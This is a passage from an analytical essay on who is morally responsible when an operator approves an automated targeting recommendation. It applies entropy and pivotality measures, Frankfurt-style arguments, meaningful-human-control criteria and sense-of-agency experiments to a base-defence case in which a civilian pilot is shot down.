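The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, and the measured and felt shares had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are high, but they compare only six group averages, and two sets of numbers can rise and fall together without matching. For example, the model predicted a share of 0.12 for weak students with a strong system, but their measured share was nearly four times that in both experiments.

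Douer and Meyer found that this gap arose because the weak students overrated their own ability and gave the strong system too little weight. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and copying the coloured square, so their larger share of the outcome came from making it worse. A commander who trained operators to raise the score could end up with more mistakes.

The last column should also be read carefully. Its three questions asked how much students had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on the system more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. These questions are about contribution in a situation where nobody had been hurt. The answers also depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

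### Where the score misleads

A few simple cases show what the formula leaves out. Suppose again that the system labels 20 per cent of contacts hostile.

| What the leader does | Score |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every contact | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the label suggests | 0 |
| Uses separate evidence and always reaches the system's conclusion | 0 |
| Fires at every contact | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
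| Follows every label, except for refusing one "hostile" label in 1,000 | 0.003 |

The coin gets the maximum score because the label does not help predict it. Everything the machine's output cannot explain counts as the human contribution, including guesses, slips and fatigue as well as judgment. The contrary leader reverses every recommendation, which is about as much influence as a person could have, but scores 0 because the reversals are predictable.

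The leader who uses separate evidence is the most troubling case, because a conscientious officer working with a very good system would fit this description. The formula gives that officer the same score as one who approves everything without reading it. When two sources always agree, the calculation credits the whole overlap to the machine. We could instead measure how much uncertainty about the action remains once we know the leader's own conclusions. There would be none, so the machine's unique share would be 0. A low human score therefore means that the person added little *beyond* the machine, not that the machine did all the work.

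The last leader in the table refuses about two shots in every 10,000 contacts. If each of those two contacts is an airliner, the refusals may have saved hundreds of lives and are the best argument for having a person there. The leader's score is still 0.003, because entropy depends on how often each decision occurs, not on what is at stake.

All of these scores describe a pattern over many cases. If the leader approves every recommendation over a long record, the score is 0, whichever of the four versions of the running case the approvals resemble.

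### Measuring a single decision

Nobody can calculate the entropy of a single shot, because a single event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023) accept this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and offer two further measures for a single past decision.

The first measures how much of the relevant information came from the person. It uses three estimates of the same probability: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own observations alone, and one that combines them correctly. The person's share is the distance from the machine's estimate to the combined one, divided by the sum of the distances from each separate estimate to the combined one. (The distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, called the Jensen–Shannon distance.)

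In their example, a system's warning alone implies a 72 per cent chance that a threat is real, while the person's own observation implies only 1 per cent. Combined correctly, the two give 8 per cent. This combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the human share is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79 per cent, even though the machine is generally the better detector.

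The second measure is how reasonable the action was. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best available option, which scores 1. In the example, the person ignored the warning and the threat turned out to be real. Ignoring it still scores 1, because it was the best choice when the chance of a real threat was 8 per cent.

These two numbers distinguish the versions of the base-defence case better than the entropy score does. In version 2, the leader had only the machine's information, so the human share is 0 and approving was reasonable. In version 1, if the leader's own evidence pointed to an attack as strongly as the system's did, the share is 0.5, a fairer score for someone who independently agrees.

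Versions 3 and 4 are harder to score. In version 3, how reasonable it was to fire depends on the value the leader places on obeying orders, and a high enough value makes almost any order reasonable to follow. In version 4, it depends on whether a flight plan the leader never read counts as information the leader had. Douer and Meyer judge an action by what the person knew at the time. Taken literally, this would reward leaders for not looking at the display. An investigator could instead count everything on the display, and firing would then probably score near 0.

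The reasonableness score also depends on the units used to measure value. It is *e* raised to the power of the chosen option's value minus the best option's, so an option worth 0.1 less than the best scores 0.90. If the same values are expressed in units a tenth of the size, the difference becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.37, although the decision is the same. The score therefore reliably shows which option was best, but not how unreasonable another one was.

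### Would the pilot have died without the approval?

Another way to measure a person's contribution is to ask whether the outcome depended on it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If the action did not cause the outcome, the score is 0.

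They explain it with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, or *pivotal*, so N is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

Since the weapon needs the leader's approval, N is 0 in the base-defence case and the leader scores 1 in every version.

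Other people can score 1 as well. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man who was aiming a gun at them. Each marksman's shot would have killed him without the others, so each scores 1/3. The man himself scores 1, because they would not have fired if he had not aimed the gun. These scores add up to 2, and would add up to more if we counted the police commanders. In version 2, whoever set the filter also scores 1 if the leader would have held fire on seeing the flight plan.

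If two officers must both approve a shot, each has a responsibility score of 1 because either could have prevented it, so requiring a second signature doesn't dilute anyone's responsibility. If either officer could have fired the weapon alone and both pressed the button, each scores 1/2. If three people are on the loop and any of them could have stopped a shot but none did, all three score 1.

Shares that add up to 1 require a different calculation. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, which averages a person's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a weapon fires only if the leader approves and at least one of two sensor operators confirms the target. The leader's Shapley value is 2/3 and each operator's is 1/6. The leader's share is larger because the operators can replace each other but not the leader.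 Each person's share also depends on how many others took part, which is a drawback when trying to find out who could have prevented a death.

### Why 0 and 1 can both be correct

If a leader has approved every recommendation for years and then approves the one that kills the civilian pilot, the entropy score is 0 and the pivotality score is 1. The two scores are consistent because each compares what happened with a different alternative.

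Under the entropy score, the leader contributed nothing, because a wire carrying each recommendation straight to the weapon would have produced the same record of who was shot at. The pilot would have lived if the leader had refused this one shot, so under the pivotality score the outcome depended entirely on the leader. The dairy operator is in the same position, since a relay could have done the job, but the milk would not have been ruined if the operator had gone to look.

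Which comparison is useful depends on the purpose. Douer and Meyer rejected the pivotality measure for designing systems because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. A designer has neither, and wants to know how much an operator will contribute on average to future events. The measure can be useful to someone investigating a single death, when both are known.

Much of the public argument about automated targeting mixes up the two comparisons. An official who says that a human makes the final decision is claiming that the human is pivotal. A critic who calls the same human a rubber stamp is saying that the human's average contribution is close to nothing. Both claims can be true of all the strikes in a campaign, so neither evidence that approval was necessary nor a 100 per cent approval rate shows that the other side is wrong.

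### What the person knew, and who removed the options

Neither score accounts for what the leader knew. For that, Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

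Suppose the evidence in versions 1 and 2 gave a 5 per cent chance that the pilot was a civilian, and the flight plan raised it to 80 per cent. The leader's blame for killing a civilian is then 0.05 in versions 1 and 2, and 0.8 in version 3. It is also 0.8 in version 4 if we count what the leader should have read. This is closer to what most people would think, but it gives the same result for a leader who would have had to disobey orders and one who simply did not look. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and say that moral judgments need both. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) includes alternatives by scoring an action against a particular alternative, allowing for the drawbacks of each. An investigator could use this to compare the filter in version 2 with an unfiltered display, allowing for the time a crowded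 screen takes to read.

Research on agents that move around each other, such as vehicles, offers a measure of causal responsibility based on lost options. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Siebert and colleagues (2023) start from the intuition that someone who leaves another agent with no feasible move is totally responsible for what happens to it. Their score is the proportion of the other agent's feasible moves that someone's action takes away, compared with what that person would normally be expected to do. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the idea to groups, which is useful when a filter and an order together remove options that either alone would have left open.

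The measure was built for collisions, but we can try it on the base-defence team by counting acceptable options instead of safe moves. In version 2, the leader would have had two acceptable options, "engage" and "hold", if the display had shown the flight plan. Without it, the leader had only one. The filter removed half the acceptable options, so its designer scores 0.5. In version 3, if firing on the aircraft was unlawful, "hold" was the only acceptable option until the order about consent removed it, so whoever wrote the order scores 1.

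The result for version 3 depends heavily on what we regard as normal. If every unit in that force needs a superior's consent to hold fire, the order took away nothing that a leader would normally have had, and the person who wrote it scores 0. Someone would have to decide whether the usual practice was acceptable before calculating the score.

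## Is a decision still a person's own when only one option was acceptable?

A leader's approval can still be their own decision even when a filter or an order has taken options away. A decision is someone's own, in the sense that matters for praise and blame, if they are morally responsible for it. They can be responsible without deserving blame. For example, a surgeon who performs the only operation that could save a patient owns that decision and deserves credit for it.

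The argument that the leader in the base-defence case did not own the decision has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is morally responsible for an action only if that person could have done otherwise.
2. The leader could not have done otherwise, because "engage" was the only acceptable option.
3. Therefore the leader is not morally responsible for approving the shot.

Philosophers call the first premise the principle of alternative possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) says that both sides in the debate over free will and determinism usually took it for granted until about fifty years ago. The principle fits everyday judgments, since we do not normally blame people for what they do under hypnosis or from an irresistible compulsion. It also seems unfair to blame someone who can ask "What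 would you have had me do?" and get no satisfactory answer, as the leader in version 1 could.

### Two meanings of "could have done otherwise"

The Encyclopedia describes a man whom a mugger orders to hand over his money or lose his life. He could have refused in one sense, because he controlled his arm and knew how to say no. But any reasonable person values life above a wallet, so in another sense he could not. According to the Encyclopedia, it is unclear whether he meets the principle's requirement, because the answer depends on which facts we hold fixed.

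The argument about the leader contains the same ambiguity, and it looks convincing only if "could" changes its meaning between the premises. If "could" covers everything physically possible, the second premise is false in all four versions, because the leader could have withheld approval. If "could" covers only acceptable options, the second premise is true in version 1, but the first premise then means that people are responsible only when they have at least two acceptable options. That is implausible, because a driver who stops for a child on a crossing has only one acceptable option, and stopping is still the driver's own action.

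"Nothing else was acceptable" can still be a good defence, but a leader who offers it is justifying the decision to fire, and people can only justify decisions they made. If somebody had knocked the leader's elbow against the button, the leader would not offer reasons for firing.

The leader in version 2 has a different defence, ignorance, which the Encyclopedia treats as a separate excuse. Its example is someone who takes a colleague's lunch after reasonably mistaking it for his own. The leader should therefore be cleared because of ignorance, not because the leader "had only one option". The leader needed to see the flight plan, and even ten more options on the display would not have made up for that.

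### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the first premise is false, which would also defeat the argument. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to decide and act as Black wishes, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who had no effect on what he did. Frankfurt added that a machine could take Black's place.

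A weapon with a hidden override that fired even if the leader refused would come close to this example but not quite match it, because the leader could not have prevented the shot but could still have refused to approve it. The Encyclopedia draws the same distinction using John Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room and happily stays because he likes the company. He cannot leave, but he can decide to try. A true Frankfurt case would need a device that controlled the leader's decision as well as the weapon, and targeting software does not do that.

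Some philosophers respond to such far-fetched examples by limiting the principle to ordinary circumstances. Even if that makes the first premise true for military teams, the second premise is still false, because the leader could physically have done something else.

Frankfurt's proposed replacement for the principle is more useful here. It holds that people are not responsible for what they do if they do it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. On this view, an investigator should ask why the leader fired, not how many options the leader had.

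The answer could differ between two leaders in version 3, where orders forbade holding fire without a superior's consent. Suppose one leader reads the flight plan, suspects that an attacker filed it, and would have fired without any order. Another believes the plan and fires only because of the order. Frankfurt discussed similar cases in which a man does what a threat demands. If he had already decided to do it and acts on that decision, the threat does not reduce his responsibility. If he panics at the penalty and acts out of fear, he is not responsible. By analogy, the leader who distrusted the plan fully owns the decision.

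The leader who believed the plan has a weaker excuse than the man in Frankfurt's example, who faces a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. A reprimand is not that harsh, and the likely death of a civilian is a strong reason to accept a reprimand. Prison or the loss of the base would be harder to dismiss. The Encyclopedia notes that threats range from mild to overwhelming, with no obvious point at which they remove a person's alternatives. The approval record would look the same for both leaders, so an investigator would have to find out what each believed about the plan.

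### Doing the right thing without an alternative

The philosopher Susan Wolf accepts that people need an alternative to deserve blame, but not to deserve praise. She thinks responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*. In one of her examples, a woman sees a child drowning and jumps in to save him. Her moral commitment is so strong that she could not have stayed on the beach, but she still deserves praise. A kleptomaniac who cannot help stealing does not deserve blame.

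One common argument for the principle of alternative possibilities supports this asymmetry. If a woman deserves blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, she must have been able to refrain. According to the Encyclopedia, this reasoning is hard to extend to praise, because someone who does a praiseworthy thing has done what she ought to do.

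Wolf's view fits version 1. A leader who fired on good evidence to protect the base can own the decision, even if conscience made holding fire unthinkable. But we have to judge "the right thing" by the evidence available at the time, since the aircraft turned out to be harmless. In version 2, the leader could not have held fire for the right reason, because the display did not show it. The leader in version 4 could have held fire for the right reason, and is to blame.

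Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. In their counterexample, Joe decides to push a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Joe doesn't waver, so the device does nothing. Joe could not have done otherwise, but he is plainly to blame. Fischer and Ravizza argue that in all of Wolf's examples of excused wrongdoing, something actually influenced the person, such as a compulsion, whereas Max's device would have influenced Joe only if he had wavered.

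The same distinction can help an investigator. The filter in version 2 can support an excuse because it actually affected what the leader believed, but a backup program that would have overridden a refusal cannot excuse a leader who never thought of refusing.

### The process behind the decision

Other accounts of responsibility consider how a person came to act. Fischer and Ravizza's own theory requires "guidance control", which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises as two conditions. First, the process that produced the action must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons against the action would lead to a different one in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires people to believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may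 praise or blame them for it.

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second condition because they knowingly chose a random procedure, so they cannot blame the coin for the result. Brainwashing and strong nudging can prevent a person from meeting this condition. A display that pushes the leader hard enough towards one button might therefore weaken their ownership of the decision, although the theory provides no way to measure how hard a push is enough.

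In version 2, whether the decision was the leader's own depends on whether we count the software as part of the process that made it. The leader's thinking responded to reasons, because the leader would have held fire after seeing the flight plan. If we count only that thinking, the decision was the leader's own and ignorance excuses it. But the leader, display and filter together did not respond to reasons, because they would have produced the same shot whatever the plan said. If we include the software, then, the decision was only partly the leader's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include it, arguing that people can extend their decision-making into the machines they use.

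A literal reading of the theory would excuse the leader in version 4, the most careless of the four, because a habit of approving every recommendation within two seconds does not respond to reasons. Philosophers usually deal with this problem by considering earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The leader in version 4 is similarly responsible for letting the habit form. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends an even less demanding principle, which requires only that the person could have acted otherwise on some occasion.

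### People who cannot check the system

Looking further back does not always lead to the operator, because some operators never had a chance to examine the system they use. Van den Hoven's *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* calls the use of computers to improve human reasoning "epistemic empowerment". Van den Hoven has also described the opposite, "epistemic enslavement", in which users who cannot check a system's output are bound to accept it because they have no better basis for their beliefs. According to Rooksby's *How to be a responsible slave* (2009), van den Hoven concludes that such users are not morally responsible for the accidents they cause, but Rooksby disputes this.

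The argument is weaker when people have general reasons to doubt an output they cannot check. Stanislav Petrov could not inspect the Soviet warning satellites, but he knew enough about nuclear strategy to distrust their report. The leader in version 2 had no comparable reason for doubt. The argument is therefore strongest when the user knows little about the situation beyond what the system shows.

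Van den Hoven also limits the excuse by giving operators a duty to check their working environment before relying on it. His example is a pilot whose aircraft has a system that steers it away from collisions. The pilot should find out in advance whether the system can be overruled when necessary, or have someone else find out. A pilot who could have done this but did not may be responsible for an accident that was unavoidable by the time it happened. Designers must make such checks reasonably easy. If the team in version 2 could have learned before the shift that the display left out flight plans, it should have asked. If the manual did not mention the filter and nobody on the base knew about it, responsibility passes to the people who supplied the system.

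Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est made a related argument in 2010 about "cubicle warriors", who operate armed drones from distant control rooms. They argued that screens, software with built-in moral judgments and the speed of decisions detach operators so much from what they are doing that it is no longer reasonable to hold them responsible. Their argument is most persuasive where the screen hides facts, as in version 2. Emotional distance is a weaker excuse, because an operator who feels detached can still read a flight plan.

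### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the two conditions for guidance control into a test of meaningful human control over a whole system, including its operators.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. One example of a failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system that identifies hostile aircraft could similarly have a good record without responding to what makes an aircraft hostile.

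The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the system and another to accept responsibility. In version 2, the condition could fail even if the engineer and the leader were both conscientious. The engineer might know that the filter removes flight plans but assume that the leader will handle any moral decision. The leader might accept responsibility for every shot but believe that the display is complete.

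Version 1 can meet both conditions, since the system responded to all the evidence anyone had. In version 2, tracking fails because the system did not respond to a flight plan it had. In version 4, the software presented the plan but the leader did not respond to it, so tracking fails for the team as a whole, although the leader could easily have corrected this.

Version 3 may meet both conditions even though the leader wanted to hold fire. A system can track the reasons of designers, policymakers or commanders instead of those of its operator. Here it tracked the reasons of whoever wrote the order about consent, so the decision was under human control, but largely that person's. The philosopher Frances Kamm similarly discusses a captain who tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot or see them all shot. She traces responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. The comparison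 is imperfect because the captain wanted to put Jim in that position, while whoever wrote the order may never have imagined a civilian pilot with a flight plan.

Human control does not make a decision good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can meet both of their conditions for human control while deliberately using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack would be unlawful but clearly the commander's own.

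### Does the reasoning have to be one's own?

*Who Holds the Reins?*, a commentary published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, sets a stricter standard. It argues that people can completely control an action without the decision being theirs, if the reasoning behind it is not their own. Software that controls the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own, often without their noticing.

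A decision can be a person's own even if they can't reproduce the reasoning behind it. A patient who accepts a doctor's advice to have an operation may be unable to explain the medical reasoning, but the decision is still the patient's, because the patient judged whether to trust the doctor. A pilot who follows a collision warning without calculating the other aircraft's path is in much the same position. People can decide well or badly when to rely on someone else's reasoning.

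Reasoning for oneself is not enough to give a person control either. If the leader in version 2 had ignored the recommendation and drawn their own conclusion from what the display showed, the filter would have affected that conclusion just as much.

The commentary is more convincing when it suggests that human oversight may be illusory if the person relies on the same information as the machine. It also treats control over reasoning as a matter of degree. A leader who relies on a recommendation for good reasons owns the decision to rely on it, but may have little control over why the system ranked "engage" first. If the recommendation is wrong, we should ask the leader why it seemed trustworthy and the people behind the system why it was wrong.

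### Commanders have always relied on staff

The main objection to treating this as a new problem is that commanders have always chosen among options that other people prepared. Staff officers read reports that the commander never sees, discard most of them, draft a few plans and recommend one, yet people still regard the decision as the commander's.

The comparison holds for judging the leader. If a clerk rather than a filter had thrown away the flight plan in version 2, the leader would have seen the same display, had the same 20 seconds and been exactly as responsible. In version 3, a person wrote the order anyway. A leader who signed a staff recommendation without reading it would be just as careless as the leader in version 4.

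It matters whether a person or software prepared the options. If a clerk discarded a plan, we can ask why and blame the clerk if the answer is poor. The clerk has what Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, calls responsible agency: the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response. Nyholm argued that an automated car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. The contrast is weaker now that a language model can produce reasons on request, but those reasons may not describe what led to the recommendation, and the software bears no consequences if they are bad.

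Staff can also raise doubts without being asked. On the USS Vincennes, an officer called out that the approaching aircraft might be commercial. A filter shows what it has left out only if someone designed it to.

Faulty software can also mislead more teams than a careless clerk can, because the same filter may remove flight plans at every base that uses it. A commander who has worked with a staff officer for a year has some idea of when to trust that officer, but an update can change how software behaves overnight. These differences are good reasons to check software more carefully than staff work, and they make it harder to find someone who can explain an omission, but the decision still belongs to the leader rather than the machine.

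### Could the decision belong to the machine?

A machine could own a decision only if it were a responsible agent. Nyholm distinguishes several levels of agency. A simple robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced system also follows rules. Automated cars and military robots do this under the supervision of people who can stop or change them, but neither they nor the simpler systems have responsible agency.

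Nyholm compares these systems to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. In the same way, commanders are responsible for a military robot if they set its goals and can stop using it. Engineers share that responsibility if they keep modifying the robot to suit the commanders.

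Nyholm suggests working out who is most responsible by asking who could stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. In version 2, the leader could stop the shot, the filter followed the preferences of its designers or their customer, and the engineers understood it best. Nyholm does not say how to weigh these answers against one another.

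Some people would object that software cannot collaborate with anyone, because it does not share their goals in the way even a child can. If so, the system is a tool, and people are responsible for how they build and use it. The decision would still belong to people, but for a different reason.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) is more open to machine responsibility. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Companies, states, and some AI systems can meet this definition. List argues that a sufficiently autonomous system is an agent distinct from its makers, much as adults are distinct from their parents, and that it might under certain conditions be responsible for what it does. But he regards some less autonomous systems as advanced tools. Software that recommends one of three options and waits for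 approval is probably such a tool.

List's account of the people around an AI system is more useful for the running case. These people can be responsible for what the system does if they operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Operators are responsible if they act knowingly, willingly and without coercion. The leader in version 2 did not know about the flight plan, and the leader in version 3 may have acted under something like coercion. The leader in version 4 has neither excuse and could have learned about the plan by reading the display.

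The comparison with companies also suggests the armed force itself as a possible owner of the decision. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that treating the company itself as a responsible agent might have avoided this. In version 2, the engineer, the buyer and the trainer might each have made a mistake that seems too minor to account for a death. We could then hold the armed force responsible for a procurement and training system that allowed those mistakes to combine.

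### The responsibility gap

List's proposal is partly a response to the worry that sometimes nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their manufacturers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible.

Nyholm summarises a similar argument by Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to be responsible for what such a weapon does. The programmers cannot fully predict or control its actions, and the commanders' orders do not fully determine them. Holding the weapon itself responsible makes no sense, because it cannot suffer punishment.

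Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. If people choose to use dangerous equipment they know behaves randomly, we can hold them responsible for the harm it does. List agrees that unpredictability is probably not enough to excuse manufacturers and operators, but still thinks gaps in responsibility are possible, because a complex system might cause harm even if everyone involved takes proper care. Nyholm, too, accepts that there could be a gap if people lost control of a highly autonomous robot.

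Sparrow's argument does not fit the base-defence team well, because it is about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas the team's leader approves each shot. But there can be a responsibility gap even with that approval. Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition List adopts, says there is a gap if something that we don't treat as a responsible agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

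By this definition, version 1 has no gap, because a person who made the same recommendation on the same evidence would have deserved no blame. Version 2 has a gap unless somebody was careless with the filter, because a person who had the flight plan and recommended firing without mentioning it would normally have been to blame.

To prevent such gaps when autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions, List suggests that regulators could either permit only systems that can function as moral agents or require an arrangement that transfers liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous given the technical difficulties, and that a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the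 group responsible. For example, a contract can determine who pays compensation, but signing it isn't enough to make someone deserve blame.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the main accounts to the leader in each version.

| Account | Version 1: facts | Version 2: hidden evidence | Version 3: cost of refusing | Version 4: failure to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility requires a physical alternative | Could be responsible | Could be responsible, but ignorance excuses | Could be responsible | Responsible |
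| Responsibility requires an acceptable alternative | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Frankfurt | Responsible, with a good justification | Ignorance excuses | Depends on why the leader fired | Responsible |
| Wolf | Responsible, may deserve credit | Not to blame | To blame if able to resist the order | To blame |
| Guidance control | Responsible, with a good justification | Depends on whether the filter is part of the process | Depends on how far the order prevented a response to reasons | Responsible, if only through earlier choices |
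| Tracking and tracing | Under human control | Not under human control | Mainly under the control of the order's author | Leader could have exercised control |

Under all of these accounts, the leader in version 4 is responsible and the leader in version 1 is not to blame. The accounts differ on whether the leader in version 1 owned the decision. If ownership requires an acceptable alternative, that leader did not own it. But the same requirement would also mean that an officer who correctly identified an attacker and saved the base deserved no credit, which is a strong reason to reject it.

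Most accounts clear the leader in version 2, but those that assess the whole system also call for an inquiry into the filter and the people who approved it.

Version 3 is harder because the accounts call for different evidence. Frankfurt's principle requires knowing what the leader believed and why the leader fired. Tracing requires knowing who wrote the order and whether that person understood what it would do when no superior could be reached. An inquiry could find both people at fault, because moral responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

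## Do operators feel responsible, and whom do others blame?

Philosophers ask whether the leader in the base-defence case is responsible for the pilot's death. Psychologists study whether people in such positions feel responsible, and whom observers blame. Neither feeling responsible nor being blamed shows that someone *is* responsible, since a leader may feel nothing after being careless or feel guilty for life despite doing nothing wrong, and observers can blame the wrong person. Feelings and blame still matter because someone who doesn't feel responsible may check less carefully, and someone who expects to be blamed for refusing may not refuse.

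### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people. In *Action-effect binding and agency*, Schwarz, Burger and colleagues (2018) had people press a key that produced a tone, then asked, "How strongly do you feel that you caused the first tone?" They answered on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". Their ratings were much lower when the tone came 1.25 seconds after the key press than when it came immediately.

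People may answer such questions in ways that make them look better, and they may not know what influenced them, so many researchers use an indirect method. When people press a key that produces a tone, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, which makes the interval seem shorter. Early experiments found less of this shortening, or none, when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved the person's finger. Researchers call the effect intentional binding and treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

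Critics think the compression reflects a belief that one event caused another, whether or not anyone intended it. In a virtual-reality experiment described in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, binding was equally strong with and without a deliberate action once the researchers matched the timing and location of what participants perceived. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes produce binding too. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, binding accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's own reports of agency, an amount that could easily be due to chance.

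If the critics are right, the method would be little help in comparing the four versions of the base-defence case. The leader's approval fires the weapon in every version, so a measure of perceived causation could give the same result for a leader who studied the display and one who ignored it.

### One key, three keys or seven

The closest laboratory match to having one option is *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013). The researchers analysed data from 23 people who pressed keys on a seven-button pad while watching a fast-moving clock hand. Participants could press any key in some blocks, any of three in others, and only one in others. A tone followed 0.2 seconds after each press, and participants reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. The researchers compared these reports with reports from when a press or tone occurred without the other.

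| Keys allowed | Press seemed later by | Tone seemed earlier by | Total binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 ms | −11 ms (it seemed later) | 12 ms |
| Three | 6 ms | 24 ms | 30 ms |
| Seven | 47 ms | 20 ms | 67 ms |

Binding increased with the number of keys, as Barlas and Obhi had predicted, but the evidence is weak. Only the difference between one key and seven was statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the unexpected direction. A two-tailed test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold. The standardised effect was fairly small, at about 0.4.

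The seven-key result has a further problem. When a tone followed, participants misjudged the time of their key press by almost the same amount (11 to 13 milliseconds) however many keys they could use. The press seemed to shift so much with seven keys mainly because participants judged it to be unusually early when *no* tone followed. Barlas and Obhi argue that subtracting one judgment from the other removes any effect of mental load, but it is odd that a measure of how people link an action to its effect depends so heavily on trials without an effect.

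The experiment resembles the base-defence case in that all seven buttons were always there, so participants with "one option" could physically have pressed another but were not allowed to. It otherwise differs greatly, because every button produced the same tone, so the choice did not affect the outcome, and no machine had recommended a button. Barlas and Obhi also did not ask participants how much control they felt.

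In later work, *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) varied the number of permitted keys from one to four and found that it affected both binding and ratings of control. Weller et al. (2020) report that free choice increased felt agency in most studies that used direct ratings. But a single option does not remove the feeling altogether. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the original binding experiment found a strong effect with only one key, perhaps because participants could still choose when to press it. The leader in the base-defence case can also choose when to act, but only within 20 seconds.

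### Acting under orders

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one condition, the agent freely chose between a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent a little money, and a key that did not. In the other, an experimenter told the agent which key to press. A tone followed every press, and the agent estimated the delay.

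The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium. Civilians perceived shorter delays when they chose freely than when they followed orders, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. Cadets showed no such difference because their estimates were already long when they chose freely (0.66 standard deviations longer than the civilians'), not because they felt like authors of their actions even under orders.

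The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. The senior cadets, much like the civilians, showed a difference between free and ordered actions, with an effect size of 0.60. The junior cadets and privates again showed no difference. Caspar and colleagues suggest that a career of following orders weakens the sense of agency even in free decisions, and that training officers to be accountable may restore it.

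They call this interpretation tentative, because they compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people through their training. Education could explain part of the difference, since the senior cadets had master's degrees and privates need only an elementary school certificate. The difference is less likely to come from people with a strong sense of agency staying on to become officers, because the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The doubts about what the binding effect measures also apply here.

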